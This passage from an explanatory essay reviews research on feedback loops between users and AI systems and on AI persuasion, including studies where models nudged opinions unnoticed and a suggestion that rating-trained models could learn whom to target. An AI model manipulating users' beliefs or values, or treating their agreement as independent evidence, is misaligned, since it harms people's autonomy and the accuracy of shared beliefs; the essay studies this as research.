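
(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

With 100 users and both weights at 0.05, the product is 0.25, so the echo fades and everyone eventually finds the right answer. With both weights at 0.2, the product is 4, so the echo quadruples on every round trip and outweighs new measurements, and the group becomes certain of a wrong answer. Qiu and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the product is above 1. The users mistakenly treat the AI as an independent source when it is partly repeating what they told it. An AI makes the same mistake when it suggests a value to a suggestible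 person and takes her agreement as evidence.

The threshold may be harder to cross with millions of users than it looks, because people and AI systems may give less weight to each individual in a larger group. The theorem is also about beliefs that can be true or false, and it is less clear how it would apply to values, where there may be no measurement that could correct the group.

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with 100 copies of a language model that played people with opinions on a political or social question. In every round, each copy consulted an "authority" that had summarized the whole group's opinions. Opinions converged near one end of the scale on all four questions. This shows that the loop can occur in ordinary language. However, the researchers had told the copies how much to trust the authority, and real people may be more stubborn.

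Their evidence from real people comes from about 840,000 conversations, held over a year on a website that gave access to ChatGPT. They measured the variety of concepts related to morality, politics and religion in users' messages. Over the year, variety fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5. On their main measure, the trend also turned downwards at each of the three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model. When they followed individual heavy users, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after the switches, but only two of these results were statistically significant.

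The researchers call this evidence preliminary. It concerns the subjects people raised with a chatbot, and doesn't show whether their views moved towards the model's. Someone who asks about fewer moral questions may have begun using the chatbot for other work.

Most evidence that people move towards a model's own view comes from single sessions. Rahman and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which people wrote about a debate with help from a language model that favoured one side. The participants' later opinions leaned towards that side, and most had not noticed the model's influence. It is unclear whether the effect builds up over months of use. Repeated conversations might renew it before it fades, or people might learn to discount a source whose opinions they know.

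### Why there is no figure for how manipulable values are

In the earlier example of a partly manipulable person, k was the probability that she would adopt a value the AI suggested. These results don't necessarily measure k, though some look similar to it. For instance, among participants who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to Hackenburg and colleagues' AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human persuader.

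But 48% is not an estimate of k, because it counts a participant who moved from 49 to 51 as converted, just like one who moved from 5 to 95. Average shifts are just as ambiguous, since an average of 13 points could mean that everyone moved by 13 or that 13 people in 100 crossed the whole scale. The policy results are also weak evidence about values. Someone who hears that a policy would reduce poverty may come to support it because she cares about poverty as much as she did before.

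The two studies that came closer to testing values have different gaps. Rahman and colleagues asked about values in general, but their chatbots weren't trying to change those values, and they took their last measurement only one task later. Teng and colleagues' chatbot was trying to persuade people, and they followed up after two weeks, but they asked only about acts that participants had already rated. To estimate k, researchers would have to choose a value, randomly assign people to an AI that tried to change it or to one that didn't, and check much later whether the first group made different choices in situations the AI had never mentioned.

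Even that experiment would give a figure for only one value, one group of people and one AI. A model trained on users' ratings might be more persuasive than one that researchers had instructed to persuade, because it could learn whom to target. Testing this on real people would mean training a model through interactions with them. Williams and colleagues used simulated users instead, citing cost and possible ethical problems.

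The figure would also depend on which changes count as manipulation. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Someone who considers any change caused by accurate information legitimate would exclude part of the measured effect, while someone who thinks a person can't weigh 37 claims in 15 minutes might count all of it.
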